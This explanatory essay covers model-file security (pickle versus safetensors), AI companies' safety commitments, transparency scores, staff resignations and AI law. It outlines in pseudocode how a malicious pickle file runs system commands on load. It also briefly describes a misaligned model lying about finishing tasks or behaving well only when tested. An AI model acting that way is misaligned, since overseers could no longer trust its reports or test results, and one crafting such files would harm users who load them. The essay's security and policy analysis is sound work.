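Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed model card increases downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with downloads of similar models whose documentation didn't change. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (confidence interval 11% to 48%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch, but the difference between the batches could also be due to chance.

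Even a reliable increase in downloads wouldn't show that cards make anyone safer. A frank card should deter some users, such as a hospital that learns from it that nobody has tested the model on patients. To measure safety, researchers would have to check whether people given a good card choose more suitable models or misuse them less often.

### A model file that can run code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are large tables of numbers. For years, developers usually saved these with pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and these instructions can tell the computer to fetch a function and run it. In outline, an ordinary model file works like this:

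```
fetch the function that builds a table of numbers
run it on the saved weights
```

An attacker can use the same two steps for something else:

```
fetch the function that runs system commands
run it on "delete all files"
```

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found files on Hugging Face that only have to be loaded to steal login details or give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer.

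Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a short description of each table, including its name and number type, and the rest is numbers. The format has no instruction for running a function, so a malicious file can't make the loading software run one. Like a parameterised query, safetensors keeps data separate from commands. The drawback is that a safetensors file can't contain the program that uses the weights, so people have to get that separately.

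PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, kept pickle but added a restricted loader that runs only a short list of functions needed to rebuild tables of numbers and similar simple data. Developers could choose this loader from 2022, and PyTorch (2025) made it the default in a release on 29 January 2025. If a file needs a function that isn't on the list, loading fails, and the error message should include instructions for permitting it. Developers can still switch off the restriction entirely.

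### Warnings before the switch

People had publicised the danger of pickle since 2011, and PyTorch's documentation acknowledged it. Even so, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes the danger as widely known among computer security specialists but "not common knowledge in the broader ML community". *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models still used pickle in 2023.

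Hugging Face then made switching very easy. Its conversion tool creates a safetensors copy of a model and sends the owner a request to add it, much as Dependabot proposes software updates. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 43,000 of these requests. Owners had accepted 13.9% and left 83.5% open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

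Anyone can request a conversion of anyone else's public model, so many of these owners had probably stopped maintaining theirs. Others were reasonably concerned, because some converted models crashed or gave different results. Security also wasn't everyone's priority. One developer said that safetensors was useful more for faster loading than for security.

The conversion tool still accounted for most of the early switching. Casey and colleagues tracked 1,032 repositories (the folders in which developers publish a model) that predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. Of the 418 changes that added a safetensors file, 95.7% came from the tool. Nearly all the owners kept the old pickle file too.

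New models were easier to move to a safe format. After an outside audit found no flaw in safetensors that would let a file run code, Hugging Face changed its widely used Transformers library to load the safetensors version when a model offered both formats. Then, in *transformers 4.35.0*, the library began saving PyTorch models as safetensors by default. Developers who used the same save command as before now produced a safe file, whether or not they had heard of the problem.

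PyTorch's warnings before its own switch had a different purpose. From version 2.4, they told developers that the default was going to change, so that they could adapt their code before the switch in version 2.6. *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True by default*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, also gave a reason to act: an intern at ByteDance had reportedly sabotaged the training of AI models by hiding code in saved model files. We don't know how many developers changed anything because of the warnings, but the new default took effect whether or not they did.

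PyTorch has since made a similar change to its tool for downloading models together with their code. The tool used to run code from unknown sources after showing only a warning. Since *torch 2.11.0*, it asks the user for confirmation first.

### How many unsafe files are left?

No single study has followed the share of pickle files from the first warnings to the present. The available figures measure different things.

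| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Estimated share of open models using pickle | 80% |
| March 2025 | Popular repositories containing a pickle file | 44.9% |
| 2025 | Share of Hugging Face's model storage in safetensors or GGUF | Over 90% |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | Popular repositories created in this period that contain a pickle file | 9.3% |

The second figure comes from Kellas and colleagues. The third comes from *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025). It mainly reflects the largest models because it measures storage. GGUF is another format that stores data without instructions. The last figure comes from *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), which counted 929 such repositories out of 10,023.

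The fall from 44.9% to 9.3% exaggerates the speed of the change, because Kellas and colleagues included old repositories while Qin and colleagues looked only at new ones. An old repository stays in the count until someone deletes its pickle file, even if it also offers safetensors. The 9.3% figure is a better guide to what developers do now, and it suggests that pickle has become the exception for new models.

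Download figures can also understate use of the safer format, safetensors. Monthly downloads from repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, but about 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion came from repositories that also contained safetensors files, which Transformers loads by preference.

The defaults probably caused much of the shift, since most owners ignored a request that needed only their approval, while new models moved to the safe format in large numbers. But EleutherAI also reported that safetensors loaded files around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, so some developers would have switched without any concern for security. Developers would have been less willing to accept a safe default that slowed their work.

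Some developers can't use PyTorch's safer, restricted loader. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would reject. Some libraries switch off the restriction so that such models keep working. The text-analysis library flair does this, so anyone who loads a model through it in the usual way loses PyTorch's protection without having chosen to.

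These users have to rely on scanners that search model files for malicious code, and scanners raise many false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Hugging Face displayed results for 8,859 files in their sample and labelled 21 of them "unsafe", but all 21 were harmless. In *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the security company Protect AI reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Because scanners raise so many false alarms, most of these issues may not be attacks.

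The safer loader has also had a flaw. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an attacker could craft a file that corrupted memory and might run code despite the loader's restriction. PyTorch fixed this in version 2.10.0. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found six previously unknown ways to run code through tools advertised as loading complete models securely, including one with a setting called "safe mode". In their survey, such names led users to trust the settings. Sharing a whole model is a harder problem than storing its weights, so the results aren't evidence against safetensors, but they show that a default with a reassuring name can make people less careful than they should be.

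### Which AI risks resemble the pickle problem?

Pickle was a nearly ideal case for a technical default. Other AI risks differ from it in whether anyone can define the flaw, whether a fix exists, whether outsiders can check for the flaw, and whether the developer suffers if things go wrong.

| | Is the flaw defined? | Is a fix known? | Can outsiders check? | Does the developer bear the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
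| Unsafe file loading | Yes | Yes, for weights | Yes, by inspecting the file | Often, when loading other people's models |
| Leaked training data | Partly | Partly | They can prove a leak, but not its absence | Partly, through lawsuits and fines |
| Missing or weak tests for dangerous capabilities | Partly | Partly | Only with access to the model and the test results | Mostly not |
| Misaligned goals | Only for specific behaviours | No | Very little | Partly, along with everyone else |

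Even for pickle, the incentives were imperfect, because a malicious file harms the developers who load it, but a developer who publishes a harmless pickle file loses nothing by doing so. That may be one reason so many owners left the conversion requests open.

Leaked training data is the next closest case. Language models can memorise passages from their training text and repeat them. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 by getting GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages, some with people's names and phone numbers. Exact repetition is easy to define, but harm is harder to define because repeating a phone number from a company's website is very different from repeating one from a private message. Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicate passages before training, and tools could do this by default. Stronger protections usually make the model less capable. The people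 whose data leaks have no control over which methods the developer uses.

Tests for dangerous capabilities check, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The largest AI companies have promised to run such tests. Outsiders can easily see whether a company has published a report, but it is much harder to judge whether the tests were any good. The developer has to decide which tasks to include, how hard to try to get the model to do them, and what result would be too dangerous. If those choices are poor, the report may be no more useful than a one-sentence impact statement.

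Safe defaults are harder to maintain in openly released models. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further to remove the refusals. The developer also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a software company can at least send out an update to fix a flaw in its product.

A model has misaligned goals if it pursues something its developers didn't intend. Researchers can define and test for particular behaviours, such as lying about whether a task is finished. But no test shows what a model would do in every situation, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did. No default prevents misaligned goals the way the safetensors format prevents a weights file from running code when it is loaded. Toolmakers can still set defaults that limit the damage, such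 as restricting which files an agent may change, but these don't correct the model's goals.

### Is security a good model for AI safety?

Some researchers think AI developers should copy much more from security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) argues that AI researchers could learn from both the mistakes and the successes in the history of vulnerability disclosure, because the difficulties they now have with reporting flaws mirror its early years. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes that someone who finds a security flaw in a model should report it to the provider, which would assess the report under a published policy. If the provider refused to treat it as a security flaw, the finder could ask the CVE programme to give it a number.

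Others doubt the comparison goes that far. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) says the analogy between security vulnerabilities and the limitations of AI systems is imperfect, and that bias may need different treatment from safety problems because their causes and remedies differ.

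Companies have made a similar argument. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle reports of flaws, quotes OpenAI as saying that model security issues are poorly suited to rewards for outside researchers because they aren't separate vulnerabilities it can fix directly. The study found that 82% of vendors had no disclosure policy specific to AI, though some of those vendors may believe their ordinary policy is enough.

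OpenAI's argument is convincing about repairs but not about reporting. A company may be unable to fix a model's tendency to give dangerous advice as cleanly as a programmer fixes a query that is vulnerable to injection. Retraining might reduce the problem without removing it, or cause a new one. But the company still needs to know about the flaw so that it can warn users, restrict the model or delay a wider release. A disclosure policy is therefore worth copying even for flaws that nobody knows how to fix.

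Security's public records are harder to copy. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, by September 2022, its contributors knew of only one CVE entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model, which concerned a spam filter. Other models were not necessarily safe. Participants in the workshop behind the report said that AI flaws attract so much attention that companies have strong reasons not to disclose them, and some may prefer not to look for them at all.

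## Do AI companies keep safety commitments, and what does law add?

The largest AI companies have promised governments to look for dangerous flaws in their models and report what they find. Several research groups have checked how well companies keep such promises, but they could use only what the companies publish. A low score may therefore mean that a company did little or only that it disclosed little.

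### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments on AI. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no items drawn from the commitments. For each company and item, two researchers separately judged the public evidence available by the end of 2024. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team discussed the rest. On average, companies satisfied 53% of the items. OpenAI satisfied the most, with 25, and Apple the fewest, with four.

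Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 had published no evidence of any of the three protections the researchers looked for, such as a programme for detecting disloyal employees. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks. A low score here doesn't necessarily mean poor security, because describing the protections in detail could help a thief, and some of the signers hardly develop models of their own.

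The second-lowest average score, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for this score, because a reward works only if people know about it.

The highest score was 92%, for labelling AI-generated images and sound. It is inflated because many of the companies don't make such models but got full marks anyway. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

These scores can't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they would probably have done that anyway to attract customers. The commitments, like CISA's Secure by Design pledge, had no baseline and nobody monitoring progress. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did for each commitment and what they would not have done without it.

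In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers for such an account, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies gave evidence of attack testing, labelling and spending on safety research, but less evidence of sharing information or rewarding reports from outsiders.

### Frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had done so. Six others had signed but not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

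Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for a detailed, firm commitment, with lower scores for phrases like "may consider". The median total was 18%.

This table sets the results beside those for the White House commitments. A dash means that the study didn't score the company.

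| Company | White House items satisfied | Seoul framework score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| IBM | 53% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Adobe, Salesforce | 50% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |
| Inflection | 37% | No framework |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% | – |
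| Apple | 13% | – |
| G42 | – | 24% |
| xAI | – | 16% |
| Magic | – | 11% |
| Naver | – | 10% |

Wang and colleagues' text gives Adobe 36.7%, but their averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%.

OpenAI scored 83% in Wang and colleagues' study and 33% in Stelling and colleagues', but the scores are compatible because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse. Stelling and colleagues compared companies' written policies with what people expect of a nuclear power station, so OpenAI's 33% measures how well its policy meets that standard, not what share of its promises it kept.

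The benchmark was demanding but partly realistic. A company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where that company would score 75% and the median was 20%. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits.

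Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger not yet identified. Several also judged risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

Some companies revised their frameworks during the assessment, and the researchers rescored them. Some of these revisions weakened commitments without a clear explanation. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it was too generous.

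### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their main models, whether or not they have promised to. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items, with one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time.

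The index's average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Much of the drop could be due to a harder test, because only nine items stayed the same, 55 were new and some of the others became stricter. The set of companies changed too. Individual reversals are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but not its 2025 one. Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 companies prepared a report for the index, compared with seven of the 23 that the researchers contacted in 2025. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six of the others, including Anthropic and xAI.

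Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

Companies could respond to their draft scores, and these exchanges raised the average by almost ten points, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering researchers. Of the companies that declined to take part, one said it wasn't an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

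### A published policy and what the company does

xAI's framework included a commitment to share the results of its safety tests. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. An early draft of the framework had also set specific limits for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on tests of hacking ability, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them. A company can't break a limit it has deleted, so a check of xAI's conduct against its final policy would have missed this.

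The scores can also underrate a company, because all three groups of researchers would give a low score to one with careful internal procedures but a short public document. Even a detailed promise may achieve little, since a company could commit to outside audits and then choose an auditor with little expertise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a company that does more than it publishes from one that does less.

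Employees can see more, and in 2026 some of them went public.

### Staff who left

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

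A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slower AI progress. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. We can't tell from the order of events whether the resignation affected the essay's timing, because Amodei may already have been writing it.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and published his criticism in The Atlantic on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. A US review board had similarly blamed Microsoft's security culture two years earlier. Robinson wrote that OpenAI's approach of looking for problems after releasing a product and then improving its safeguards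 "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

OpenAI also delayed a model release over safety concerns that autumn, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The delay was a change in conduct, but nothing in these reports connects it to Robinson's departure.

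On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. It is not known whether people followed the advice, or whether following it would make the companies safer. If many safety-minded employees left, a company would have more trouble hiring and might change course to keep the rest. But it would also lose the people most likely to object to a dangerous decision, and the public would lose informed witnesses like Robinson.

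Amodei also sees competition for staff as a way to change companies, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that, "almost without fail", those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. A rival could also respond by advertising the practice more than using it.

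### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It wanted the time mainly to improve the protection of its model weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

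In Wang and colleagues' study, Anthropic was one of the three best companies at showing that it protected its model weights. Anthropic later judged its own security inadequate, which suggests that a good score relative to other companies guarantees little.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of the delay with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two or three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The six-week delay has such a small effect largely because Anthropic delayed only the pretraining run and continued its research. Its researchers can keep finding better methods, which the next model will use when training starts.

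Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions could be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead in six weeks while barely affecting when somebody builds a dangerous model. Lifland's figure also leaves out the purpose of the delay. If better security stops a thief from copying the next model, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

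Anthropic also announced an experiment that may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the coming acceleration in AI development would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development.

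A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Outsiders can't tell from public information, because companies disclose little about their computing power. On the transparency index, Anthropic scored at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing and the other resources behind a model. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, would be better placed to find out.

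### What the law requires

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals that don't. For the same reason, many British device makers said they preferred regulation to competing on security. Amodei now wants a federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing and waiting periods. Several governments already have their own rules.

| Rule | What it requires | Who checks | Penalty | Change in conduct so far |
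|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | New compliance documents |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most capable models, risk assessment and reduction | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, records and human oversight | Mainly national authorities | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Main duties postponed |
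| US release controls | Early government access to top models | Federal government | Officially none, but export controls can block a model | One withdrawal and one limited release |
| White House Accord | Internal safety team, outside auditor, board oversight | Auditors hired by the companies | None | Too early to tell |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made the voluntary frameworks a legal duty for large developers. These developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so a release without one, like Grok 4's, could now lead to a fine. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as violating a framework is still legally unclear. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because "we may consider stopping" is much harder to break than "we will stop training if the model passes this test".

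The fine is tiny for companies that spend billions on computing, although an official finding that a company broke its own safety policy might drive away customers and staff. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Stelling and colleagues scored the company's older voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

The EU's penalties are much larger. A fine of 3% of yearly turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office.

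Signers of the code scored slightly higher on the transparency index than other companies, mostly because they published more about matters such as permitted uses. This is weak evidence of the law's effect, because the companies that signed may already have been more open, and the researchers gathered most of their information before the duties began in August 2025.

The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are untested because they do not apply yet. An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the first of these duties would have applied. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month.

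The clearest effect on what companies released came from the US government. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the result is a licensing system in practice.

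A government that can withdraw a product within days has more power over companies than a pledge or a transparency score does. Outsiders can't judge whether the administration used that power to make anyone safer. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Companies can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it equally to every company. Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block dangerous models, but under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions.

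### An accord with deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord originally had no dates. At a meeting in early December, the companies agreed to form internal teams to monitor the safety of their models and to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Companies that miss the deadline face no penalty. The dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

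Specific dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since each company will either have named an auditor by January or not. But the companies are due to hire auditors before the control standards are ready, so the first auditors may start work without an agreed standard.

Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, who may hesitate to criticise a client. Amodei proposes that government agencies or government-licensed organisations do the testing. The accord could still lead to law, as Britain's voluntary guidelines for devices did. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

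### The case against mandates

Nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks that a law would have to limit. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, even the best practices from all twelve companies combined would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, so a legislator who wanted to require good practice in this area would have little to copy. Lifland thinks disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable given the current state of the science, but he would still let the government block models because he trusts the companies less than the government.

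This problem partly caused the EU's postponement. The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, so enforcing the original date would have meant penalising companies for not meeting them.

Mandates can also divert effort into paperwork. Anthropic's staff had to spend time writing its second framework, and a company that operates in California and the EU has to meet two overlapping but different sets of requirements. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, use the same one in several countries and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. That flexibility is valuable while people are still learning what works, but it is harder to defend for well-understood measures such as internal audits, which most of the twelve companies had left out of their frameworks.

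Rules about AI also become outdated quickly. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and others of that generation. By September, when more companies signed, the White House had changed the definition to models more powerful than each company's own best. The transparency index replaced more than half of its items after two years, partly because the old ones didn't cover newer practices such as training on AI-generated data. A legislature would need much longer to make such changes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as very slow.

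Amodei nevertheless wants a law, but one that leaves some of the details to an agency. His proposed waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and the agency could lengthen it substantially as models improve. This would keep the rule up to date but give officials wide discretion, and the release controls of 2026 show that the public may learn little about how they use it. Anthropic would have to follow the law too, but it has a commercial interest in the details because a rule that fits its existing practices would cost its rivals more.

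Lifland and his colleagues would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector would then only have to determine how much computing went into research, not how dangerous a model is. Companies could still disguise research as ordinary use of their products, and a cap would slow harmless experiments along with dangerous ones. The cap would also become less effective over time, because better methods let researchers achieve more with the same number of chips.
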